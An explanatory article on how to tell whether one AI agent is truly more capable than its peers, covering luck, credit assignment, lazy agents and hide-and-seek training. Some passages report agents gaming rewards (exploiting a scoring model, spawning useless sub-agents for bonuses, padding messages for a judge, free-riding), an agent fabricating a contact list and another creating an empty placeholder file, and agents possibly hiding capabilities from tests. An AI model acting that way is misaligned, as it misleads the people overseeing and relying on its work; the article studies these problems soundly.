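# When one AI agent becomes more capable than its peers, and how the difference can be detected

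## What it means for one AI agent to be more capable than its peers

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions toward a goal over several steps. It may play a game, repair a program or negotiate a price, using the result of each action to choose the next. Developers train some agents in teams, run others as many copies side by side, and connect agents with different owners. A population is a set of agents that train together, descend from one another by selection, or interact. An agent's peers are the other members of its population, compared with it on the same tasks under the same conditions. Sometimes one member can do what its peers cannot, but distinguishing this from luck, a better tool or a more favorable position takes some care.

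Many current agents run on large language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, divides such an agent into three parts. The model is the neural network that does the planning. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to it. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to services. One design can run as many instances, each with its own context (the text it works from), so two copies of the same agent may soon hold different information.

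In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, and training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Exploration means trying actions that the policy does not yet favour; without it, the agent would never find better ones. In self-play, an agent learns against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Because exploration involves chance, two agents that start with the same policy may find different successful actions, and training then strengthens whatever each one found.

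A change in capability matters in practice because people approve agents, or groups of agents, at a particular date. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that pass a test individually can still fail as a system, and that the agents and the links between them may change after the test. If one member gets a new model or a new tool, the old results no longer describe the current group. Rearranging the same members can also make old results out of date. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) covers panels of agents in roles such as risk manager and consumer advocate, which speak in sequence before the panel approves or rejects a case. Reordering the same roles changed the share of approved cases by 21 percentage points or more, even with models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose recertifying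 agents at intervals and restricting them automatically when monitoring detects warning signs such as a sudden jump in success rates. Detecting such a jump requires a way to measure it and to rule out luck.

### Capability and performance

An agent's capability is what it can do when it tries and has the means, while its performance is the score it gets on a given occasion. An agent may score badly on a task it is capable of because a server was down, the instructions were vague, the random sampling of its next words went wrong, or it declined the task.

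Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, build their definition on philosophical work about human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They mean a general ability, such as being able to hit home runs, rather than the ability to hit one on the next pitch. A single test score is more like the result of one pitch. They also point out that every test examines an ability through a particular choice of tasks. Someone who can spot forged vases from one dynasty may not be able to spot those from another. Similarly, a lead on a benchmark reflects a lead in the underlying ability only to the extent that the tasks represent that ability.

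The word "reliably" matters in this definition because a pass rate alone does not show whether a model has lost capability or reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model starts out solving nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none, a pass rate of 90%. If it then solves six tasks every time and the other four never, its pass rate falls to 60% because it has lost the capability to do three tasks. If it instead still solves all nine tasks on some attempts, but no task on all four, its pass rate could also fall to 60% (24 passes in 40 attempts), but it has lost only reliability, since it can still do every task it could do before.

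Researchers have not agreed on how often an agent must succeed at a task before it counts as capable of it. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's range if the chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reserves "feasible" for tasks whose success probability is well above zero, to exclude lucky guesses, and treats anything below about 2.3% as practically impossible. A model that succeeds on 1.5% of attempts would therefore count as capable under only the first definition.

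The 2.3% comes from a calculation that applies whenever an agent fails every attempt at a task. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $K$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^K$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/K$. After 128 failures in 128 attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 2.3%. A single failure in one attempt only rules out rates above 95%. These bounds assume that the agent was trying. Reid and colleagues note that one example shows a capability exists, but no test can prove its absence in an agent with a reason to hide it.

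### Two measures of a lead

The capability gap is an agent's success rate minus the median success rate of its peers on the same tasks. If agent $i$ has success rate $s_i$, its gap is

$$g_i = s_i - \operatorname{median}_{j \neq i}(s_j).$$

The median is a better yardstick than the mean here because one other very strong or very weak agent barely moves it. Divergence is the growth of this gap over time. The gap can also shrink while the leader stays exactly as good as it was: once a new technique has reached more than half of the peers, the median rises and the lead disappears. (Agents that only play each other have no fixed list of tasks, so researchers often compare them by Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses.)

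A different measure is an agent's sole passes, the set of tasks that it passes and no peer does. The table gives an invented example with five agents and ten tasks. Agent A passes tasks 1 to 9, B passes 1 to 4 and 10, C passes 1 to 6, D passes 1 to 3 and 7 to 9, and E passes 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8.

| Agent | Success rate | Median of its peers | Capability gap | Sole passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | +30 points | none |
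| B | 50% | 60% | −10 points | task 10 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 | none |
| D | 60% | 60% | 0 | none |
| E | 60% | 60% | 0 | none |

A is far ahead on the capability gap, and B is the weakest agent in the population. But B is the only agent with a sole pass, since some peer can do each task that A can do. Which measure to use depends on what the observer is worried about. A is the better choice for someone who wants one agent for varied office work. If task 10 is breaking out of a restricted computer environment, B is the agent to examine, and an average over ten tasks would have hidden its success. The capability gap can't show a large lead once the median is near 100%. An agent loses a sole pass as soon as one peer succeeds at the task once, even by accident, and the number of sole passes depends heavily on how many peers took the test.

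### Where a difference can lie

An agent's lead over its peers may be in its model's weights, the numbers in the neural network that training adjusts. Such a lead lasts across conversations, and the agent cannot simply pass it to a peer in a message.

An agent's lead can also come from what surrounds its model, including the tools it can call and its artifacts, which are things it writes and later reuses, such as a note, a skill or a piece of its own code. Tomašev and colleagues observe that agents already differ in tools and scaffolding, that scaffolding made for one domain may reduce an agent's performance in others, and that agents may borrow skills from one another. This kind of lead can therefore spread quickly. But an artifact can also reach a whole group without making any member more capable. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which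 agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people, and a Claude Sonnet agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a fitting name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list. Because artifacts can spread in this way, researchers compare agents with and without an artifact before crediting it with a capability.

An agent can also lead its peers because it has more information. An agent that has read a password, a rival's lowest price or the log of an earlier failed attempt will do better than an identical copy that has not. Reid and colleagues add that this advantage can accumulate over repeated interactions, so a widening gap in information may look like a widening gap in skill.

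Then there is the agent's budget: the time, computing power or number of attempts it gets. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts, as *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* sets out, is

$$p_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 5\%$ a single attempt succeeds one time in twenty. Twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and sixty give 95%. Two agents with the same weights can therefore differ by almost 60 points because one got twenty tries and the other got one. (This counts a task as passed if any attempt works. Outside a test, something has to pick out the attempt that worked.)

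An agent's position in its group, for instance whether it speaks first or last, can have a similar effect on what it achieves.

An evaluator can find the source of a lead by changing one thing at a time, such as giving a peer the leader's notes or giving both agents the same number of attempts, and checking whether the gap closes. If a peer catches up when given the leader's tool, the lead came from the tool. If it doesn't, the lead may come from the weights, or from a combination of the weights and the tool, because some tools only help a model that is strong enough to use them.

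Whether better tools count as greater capability depends on whether the claim is about the model or the whole agent. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat the scaffolding around it as background conditions. Reid and colleagues count the harness and scaffold as parts of the agent. Under these definitions, one agent can be more capable than another even if their models are equally capable, so it must be clear whether a comparison is between models or agents.

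### Behaviour, role and influence

Agents can behave differently without differing in capability. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) uses a naming game, in which agents exchange labels and a label can spread as a convention. The model parameters stay fixed, and the agents change only through their prompts, the interaction history they retain and random sampling. Groups with different conventions can still form. Two agents that have settled on different labels behave differently, but neither can do anything the other cannot. Researchers can measure such differences as behavioural distance, but a large distance is not evidence that one agent is more capable than another.

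An agent's role can also make it look more capable than its peers. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) describes a set of experiments in which every agent ran on the same GPT model and only the role in its prompt varied (explainer or verifier, comprehensive or selective analyst, proponent or opponent). The explainers, comprehensive analysts and proponents generally gained more influence over the communication as time went on. An observer who saw only the message traffic could easily mistake them for more capable agents.

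Influence is harder to interpret because it sometimes follows capability. *When Order Matters* (2026) paired strong and weak models in debates where agents speak in turn. Speaking first gave an agent more influence over the final majority answer. When the strong agent spoke last instead of first, it had less influence and the debate was less accurate, but it lost less influence when the gap between the two models was larger. Speaking first does not always help. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents represented people with different budget preferences and negotiated a joint budget. Later speakers ended up closer to the final result, as did agents instructed to write at length.

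*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games that mixed models from seven families. The stronger model's convention took over, and within a family, the ranking by strength matched the ranking by influence. The proposed explanation is that language models output whichever label is in the majority in their memory, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. Influence is therefore some evidence of strength, at least in games with no correct answer. It is weak evidence when the agents differ in speaking order, message length or role, and testing each agent alone on the same tasks is a far more direct check.

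### Leaders by chance

Suppose twenty identical agents each take 100 tasks with a true success rate of 50%. Each agent's score varies from test to test with a standard error of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$ points, and it will fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

The best of twenty identical agents will usually score well above the mean by chance. The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a score of about 59. The probability that a given agent scores 62 or more is about 1.05%, so the probability that none of the twenty does is $0.9895^{20}$, or about 81%. In about one trial in five, then, at least one agent scores 62 or more. The median of its peers will be near 50, so the tester sees a gap of around 12 points between identical agents.

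A tester can check whether a lead is due to luck by retesting the leader on new tasks. If the leader is no better than its peers, its expected score on 100 new tasks is 50, and its chance of scoring 62 or more again is about one in a hundred, because the tester chose the agent before this test instead of picking the best of twenty afterwards. If its true rate is 62%, it should score about 62 again. The tester should leave out the old result, because averaging a lucky 62 with a new 50 gives 56, which still looks like a lead. Rerunning the old tasks is not enough, because the leader may have scored well only because those tasks happened to suit it, and they would suit it again. For small leads, 100 tasks are too few. A true advantage of 5 points is only one standard error, and cutting the standard error to 2.5 points takes 400 tasks.

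In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on real leaderboards for language models and the agents that run on them. They randomly split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, each time picking the top entry on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. A statistical correction, which estimates the inflation by resampling tasks and reranking the entries, cut the error to 0.73 points.

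Xu and colleagues compared 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, a score that luck had inflated by an estimated 0.9 points, and the data could not clearly separate the top 13. The best score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The inflation is much lower than the nine points for the twenty identical agents, partly because there are more tasks and probably also because entries tend to pass and fail the same ones, so they share much of the luck. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the estimated inflation was 3.07 and 3.86 points. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The method covers only the luck of which tasks are in the test, and variation between runs of the same agent adds to that.

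Sole passes, where exactly one agent passes a task, can also arise by chance, and how often they do depends on the difficulty of the tasks. If twenty identical agents each succeed 50% of the time, the chance that exactly one passes a given task is about 1 in 50,000. If each succeeds only 5% of the time, the chance is $20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{19}$, or about 38%. Over 100 such tasks, a population with no leader will produce about 38 sole passes, and the luckiest agent will typically have four or five of them. This is a serious weakness of the measure, because people look for new capabilities on hard tasks. To check for luck, evaluators can give the apparent leader and its peers many more attempts at the task in question. If the leader succeeds on half of its attempts while each peer fails 128 times out of 128, luck does not explain the lead.

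Chance alone can make one agent appear to pull away from its peers. Suppose a tester scores the twenty identical agents every month, picks the one with the highest score in the final month, and plots its scores over time. The earlier scores will average 50 and the last will be about 59, so the agent will seem to have diverged. To avoid this, the tester has to choose the agent first and then track its scores on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

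## Agents that share a reward: why one learns and another stops

Developers often train a team of agents on a shared reward, meaning that every member receives the same number, based on the team's joint result. Two warehouse robots, for example, might both gain a point whenever either delivers a parcel. No agent can gain at a teammate's expense, but it is not clear from the reward alone whose actions earned it. Working out how much each agent or action contributed is called credit assignment. If training does this badly, one agent can become skilled while its partner stops doing anything useful, even if the two began as exact copies.

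### The lazy agent

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues called this the "lazy agent" problem. They trained pairs of agents in small mazes where each agent saw only a few squares around itself. In a task named Fetch, both agents start on one side of the maze, collect items on the other side and carry them back. The team scores 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each drop-off, whichever agent does it. On one of the maps, a single narrow corridor joins the two sides.

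Such a pair can be trained by a central learner that chooses both agents' moves. Each agent has eight possible actions, so the learner must compare 64 pairs of actions, and a team of five would have 32,768 combinations. Alternatively, each agent can learn separately from the team's points, although many of those points come from moves by a partner it cannot see. Both approaches did poorly. With the central learner, one agent often became active and the other idle. Once the first agent had a useful policy, the second agent's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team's score, so training discouraged the second agent from exploring.

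These invented numbers for Fetch illustrate the mechanism. Suppose agent 1 makes 10 deliveries per episode when the corridor is clear, worth 80 points in total. Agent 2 is still clumsy. If it enters the corridor, it makes one delivery but agent 1 makes four fewer, so the team makes seven and scores 56. If agent 2 enters in half of all episodes, the average score is 68. Entering therefore scores 12 points below average and staying out scores 12 above, so training makes agent 2 enter less often.

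This is a bad outcome if agent 2 could have learned to fetch items. Suppose that 200 episodes of practice in the corridor would raise the team's score steadily from 56 to 128, with both agents making eight deliveries. Entering would become better than staying out after about 67 of those episodes, when the score passes 80. If agent 2 kept entering half the time, it would reach that point in about 134 episodes of training. But training lowers the rate of entry from the start, and at a rate of 2% the same practice takes more than 3,000 episodes. Agent 2 ends up idle if it learns to keep out of the way faster than it learns to fetch items.

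This can happen even when the weaker partner doesn't get in anyone's way. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. If one player has become the better scorer, the other's shots lead to worse results on average, so it learns not to shoot. It then gets no practice at shooting while its partner gets plenty, so an early lead that came from luck can grow into a real difference in capability.

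### Measuring each agent's contribution

The remedy that Sunehag and colleagues proposed is to learn a separate value for each agent. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the total future reward that the learner expects after taking it. Their value-decomposition network writes the team's value as a sum,

$$Q(h,a) \approx Q_1(h_1,a_1) + Q_2(h_2,a_2),$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far and $a_i$ is its action. Each agent's network computes its own term from its own observations. Training compares the sum with the points the team receives and adjusts both networks to reduce the error. After training, each agent simply picks the action with the highest value in its own network, and together these choices maximize the sum. In Fetch, the two terms came to track different events, with each agent's value rising shortly before that agent dropped off an item, although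 the team reward never identified who had done it.

Networks of this kind did much better than central or separate learners across seven tasks, but on the one-corridor map of Fetch, one agent still went idle when the two had separate networks. Sharing weights helped because each agent could then use what the other learned, and adding a label for each agent's role let the pair learn the task perfectly. But shared weights caused problems in a task where one agent earned ten times as many points per apple as the other. $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are also a poor measure of each agent's contribution, because adding 20 to $Q_1$ and subtracting 20 from $Q_2$ leaves the sum and both agents' choices unchanged.

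The difference reward measures contribution more directly. It is the team's result with the agent minus the team's result without it:

$$D_i = G(\text{team}) - G(\text{team without } i).$$

In the corridor example, agent 2 receives the full 80 points under the shared reward while it stands still. Its difference reward is 0 when it stands still and $56-80=-24$ when it enters. Subtracting the points that agent 1 earned also removes the noise from agent 1's good and bad episodes. But entering is still 24 points worse than staying out, as under the shared reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent 2 does. The difference reward can therefore help an agent learn sooner which of its actions are useful, but it does not encourage practice that is harmful at first. It also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the agent, which Sunehag and colleagues note can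 be impractical to obtain.

When two agents can solve the same tasks, the difference reward can be very misleading about capability. Suppose agents A and B can each solve the same 60 tasks out of 100, and C can solve 20 others. Together they solve 80. Removing either A or B leaves the total at 80, because the other solves the same tasks, while removing C lowers it to 60. The difference rewards are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 20 for C, even though C is the least capable.

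The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the team could have assembled. If $v(S)$ is the result that a group $S$ achieves and $n$ is the number of agents, agent $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{those before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\big].$$

With three agents there are six orders:

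| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The averages add up to the team's 80 tasks, and A and B now share the credit for the 60 that both can solve. But A's Shapley value is still only half the number of tasks it can solve alone, because it measures A's share in this particular team. Without B, A's value would be 60.

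Several recent papers on language-model teams build on this idea. One of them, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), treats the Shapley value as the standard starting point for dividing credit. An exact calculation needs a result for every possible subset of the team, which means 8 results for three agents (counting the empty subset), 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Developers therefore use approximations. SHARP, a training method described in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), rewards each agent for its estimated marginal contribution, in addition to rewards for the team's accuracy and for good use of tools. Another method, M-GRPO, sets each agent's credit by comparing outcomes across different team compositions, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026).

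### Lazy agents in a language-model team

The agents in the 2017 mazes moved at the same time and could block each other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, also found laziness in a team of language models that take turns, even though each agent has to work with whatever the previous one wrote. They studied ReMA, a system that splits mathematical problems between two agents. A meta-thinking agent plans, sets intermediate goals and checks progress, while a reasoning agent carries out the calculations. The two alternate until the meta-thinking agent declares the problem finished. Both run on the same model weights and differ only in their prompts.

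ReMA trains with a version of GRPO, a method in which the model attempts each question several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The score depends only on the final answer, and every turn in an attempt gets the same credit. A reasoning agent that does nothing therefore receives the full reward whenever its partner answers correctly.

In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank. When told to finish, it copied 2,520, twice the correct answer of 1,260.

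To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each step in the conversation affected the next one. They blocked the model's attention to all the words of a step to hide it, and compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the hidden words. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small divergence indicates that the step had little influence. The divergence does not quite measure usefulness, because it may be large for a serious mistake and zero for a correct check of a finished calculation.

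They compared three settings on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With the untrained model in both roles, both agents had substantial influence and the team solved 75.0% of the problems. After ReMA training, the reasoning agent had far less influence than the meta-thinking agent, and accuracy was 74.4%. In the third setting, the trained team had prompts telling the reasoning agent never to give blank or trivial replies and the meta-thinking agent to leave the final calculation to the reasoning agent. This narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. The accuracy figures differ by only three to six problems, so they are weak evidence that laziness harmed the team. The shift in influence is better supported. In a separate run that tracked influence during training, the reasoning agent's influence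 rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training objective, which divides each attempt's training signal by its number of turns $T$. This should prevent long conversations from dominating. If $Z_t$ is the adjustment to the weights that turn $t$ would otherwise produce, the actual adjustment is $Z_t/T$. Suppose two conversations begin identically and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. If their $Z_t$ are equally large, then where the conversations diverge, the adjustment towards the short one is three times as large as the adjustment towards the long one. Blank replies tend to occur in short conversations, so training reinforces them. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others.

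Zhang and colleagues also claim that the shorter of two failed conversations is penalized less, but this part of the argument looks wrong. Dividing by a smaller number makes the adjustment larger in either direction, so the shorter failure should be penalized more. The bias towards short conversations can only come from successful attempts, and its overall strength depends on the mix of successes and failures.

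Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It drops the division by $T$. It adds a reward for influence, averaged over steps from different attempts that express nearly the same idea, so that the estimate depends less on wording. They call this "Shapley-inspired", but it does not rerun the team with different members. Finally, it lets the reasoning agent issue a restart marker that discards its earlier replies. The restart earns a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable.

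The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The single agent was trained with ordinary GRPO.

| Parameters | Single agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.70% | 42.62% | 48.07% |
| 7 billion | 55.08% | 51.97% | 58.43% |
| 14 billion | 58.05% | 57.24% | 62.49% |

On average, ReMA's two agents did worse than a single agent at every model size, while Dr. MAMR's two agents did better. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward dropped to zero after about 150 steps, but under Dr. MAMR training continued normally and both agents' influence grew. Training collapsed after 30 steps when a separate model scored each turn instead, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to exploit the scoring model.

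It is less clear how much of the gain came from reducing laziness. Restoring the division by $T$ cut accuracy on OlympiadBench from 52.34% to 47.85%, and removing the influence reward cut it to 45.31%, so both changes seem to matter. But these comparisons report only accuracy, not influence. Dr. MAMR also learned the restart marker from worked examples into which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps, and some of the gain may come from that extra training. Some of the benchmarks are also small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so one problem moves the seven-benchmark average by about half a point.

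*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey by a different Zhang (2026), describes free-riding as a more general risk in such teams and lists it among five ways agents exploit team rewards. A free-riding agent contributes almost nothing but receives the same credit as the rest. Long tasks make credit assignment harder. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, reports a system with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. A single reward at the end of a task that long carries very little information about any one step. Under uniform credit, a message that rescued the whole attempt gets the same credit as a routine one.

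Rewarding activity also causes problems. Zhang describes orchestrators (agents that create and direct others) that start useless sub-agents to collect a bonus for parallel work, and debating agents that write longer messages to please a judge. Moonshot responded by adding a bonus for sub-agents that finish their work and reducing both bonuses to zero over the course of training. The survey also notes that Shapley values assume a fixed team. When an orchestrator decides how many agents to create, part of the credit belongs to that decision, and no completed attempt shows what would have happened if it had created none.

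### When a team reward favours unlike agents

An agent that does little of one task may simply be doing another. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which team rewards make such a division of labour worthwhile. In their model, each of $N$ agents divides one unit of effort among $M$ tasks. A function $T_j$ turns the agents' efforts on task $j$ into a score for that task, and a function $U$ combines the task scores into the team reward:

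$$R = U\big(T_1(a_1),\dots,T_M(a_M)\big),$$

where $a_j$ lists every agent's effort on task $j$. The heterogeneity gain $\Delta R$ is the best reward that a team can get when its members may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when all must divide it in the same way.

Whether there is a gain depends on the curvature of these functions. A function is Schur-convex if concentrating the same total effort in fewer agents never lowers it, and Schur-concave if spreading the effort more evenly never lowers it. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave and the mean is both. If every $T_j$ is strictly Schur-convex and $U$ strictly increases with each task score, a team of different agents earns more than a uniform team, unless the uniform team's best plans all put everyone's full effort into one task. If every $T_j$ is Schur-concave, the gain is zero. The gain is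 also zero if $U$ is strictly Schur-convex and the task scores always add up to the same total, because the team then does best by putting all its effort into one task.

The table covers two agents and two goals, and an agent's effort toward a goal is how close it gets to that goal. The first row is a reward that Amir and colleagues use for covering all goals. Each goal's score is the effort of the closest agent (maximum), and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores (minimum). The last column shows the reward the team can get if one agent does nothing.

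| Task score | Team reward | Agents must act alike | Agents may differ | One agent idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | minimum | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| mean | minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| maximum | maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, two agents that act alike must each split their effort, and together they earn no more than one agent working alone. If each takes a different goal, the reward doubles. In the second row, both agents' efforts count towards each goal, so the team earns less if one is idle but gains nothing if they specialize. In the third row, one agent working on one goal earns the full reward even if the other never moves, so training gives the second agent no reason to learn.

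Amir and colleagues tested the predictions in simulations where agents had to learn to move towards goals. As predicted, agents that behaved differently from one another earned more than agents that behaved alike only when each goal's score depended on its closest agent and the team reward was the minimum or mean of those scores. The result is about differences in behaviour, which measures such as System Neural Diversity can quantify, not differences in capability. Agents with identical networks could also divide the goals between them if they could sense one another. A division of labour is therefore not evidence that an agent cannot do its partner's job, although agents with separate networks may each eventually become better at the task they practise.

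### Whether an idle agent is able

An agent may contribute little because it never acquired a skill, because it has the skill but does not use it, or because a teammate already supplies it. The maze agents with separate networks may well have never acquired the skill, since an agent that never enters the corridor gets no practice there. In ReMA, the idle agent and the dominant agent used the same weights, so the difference between them must come from their prompts and their positions in the conversation. Training may still have damaged the shared model's ability to follow the reasoning prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not test the idle agent alone or with another partner, so their results do not show whether this happened.

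The simplest check is to test the idle agent alone, under the same conditions as its partner. In the example with tasks that A and B can both solve, this would show that A can do 60 of them, although its difference reward is zero. For ReMA, the evaluator could give the reasoning agent whole problems from MATH500 and compare its accuracy with that of the untrained model under the same prompt. A similar score would mean that the agent still had the ability but had stopped using it in the team. A much lower score would suggest that training had reduced its ability, or had left it giving blank replies even when it works alone. A prompt that demands full working could help to show which of these had happened.

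An agent that fails alone may still be capable, because some skills require a partner. An agent that has learned to pass a ball or wait its turn in a corridor may look incapable by itself, and an agent that has always received a plan may never have had to make one. The evaluator can instead change the partner. In Fetch, agent 2 could be paired with an agent that stands still outside the corridor. If agent 2 starts delivering, it had the skill and was staying out of agent 1's way. In ReMA, the new partner could be a planner that sets out the steps but never calculates anything, so that a blank reply from the agent being tested leaves the problem unsolved. Testing the dominant agent in the same ways also makes sense, since its lead may depend on a partner that leaves it all the work.

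If the idle agent fails alone and with every partner, the evaluator can briefly train a copy of it on a reward for its own results and give an untrained agent the same training. If the copy improves quickly and the untrained agent does not, that would suggest the idle agent had kept much of the skill. If both learn at the same slow pace, the idle agent probably never had the skill.

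## Agents that compete: hide-and-seek and the AlphaStar league

When a team shares a reward, one agent's early lead can leave its weaker partner without practice. Competition often lets the losing side keep practicing, because each new game is a chance to find a counter-strategy. The classic examples, both from 2019, are OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Neither uses a language model, but developers now train language models in similar ways and run into the same measurement problems.

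### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an area with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each time step the hiders get a reward of 1 if no seeker sees any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. The reward does not depend directly on boxes or ramps. For the first 40% of each game the seekers cannot move and neither team gets a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

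At first the hiders learned to run away and the seekers learned to chase them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. Within about 10 million more games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

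Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" relies on a quirk of the simulation. An agent can push itself along without touching the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes they weren't using.

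Whenever one side took the lead, training began to reward the other side for countering it, which ended the lead. Ramps were of little use to seekers until hiders built shelters. After that, a seeker that happened to use a ramp to get inside earned far more reward than usual, so training strengthened the behavior. Hiders gained nothing from locking ramps away until seekers had learned to use them.

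A lead can also last. During training, a separate network estimates how well each agent is likely to do, and in the main experiments this network received information about the whole play area. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent could see, training never got past ramp use with the same amount of computing, so the hiders never learned to defend against it. Only two stages appeared in a less varied environment with no walls and one agent per team.

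In the reported experiments, the hiders and seekers all ran on the same network weights, and each agent observed which team it was on and acted accordingly. When the seekers led, the same network was therefore doing better in one role than in the other. (Giving each agent its own network led to the same six stages but took more games.) The clearer difference in capability is between earlier and later versions of the network.

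### Why the reward curve does not show progress

In hide-and-seek, the hiders' and seekers' rewards always sum to zero. If the hiders are out of sight half the time, both sides average zero, whether they are beginners wandering in and out of view or experts using ramps and shelters. A flat reward curve can therefore mean that both sides are improving at the same rate or that neither is improving.

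An agent's reward can fall while it learns a new skill. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. An observer who saw only the reward curve would have concluded that the hiders were getting worse.

Baker and colleagues also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. Shelter building was obvious from these measurements, but box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement. Such measurements also require someone to guess in advance which objects will matter.

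They also tested the agents outside the game, on five new tasks. For each task, they replaced the trained network's last layer and trained the whole network further, except in Object Counting, where they froze the network and trained only the new layer. They compared the results with those of two other networks, one trained from scratch and one first trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in.

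| Test | Task | Result after hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Remember how many of six boxes disappeared behind a wall on each side | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
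| Construction From Blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

Surprisingly, agents that had built shelters in a huge number of games learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than an untrained network did.

Baker and colleagues also ran these tests on versions of the network from each of the six stages. Scores on Lock and Return rose from stage to stage, and the last version did 20% better than the first. The version from the running-and-chasing stage was by far the best at Object Counting, and later versions lost the ability. The version from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as the others on the two building tasks.

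The paper suggests this explanation: the network's skills are entangled and hard to reuse. The tests measure how easily a network learns a new task, not what it can already do, so a poor result doesn't show that the agents couldn't build shelters, which they plainly could in the game they knew. Most of the results also come from only three training runs, which is weak evidence for small differences.

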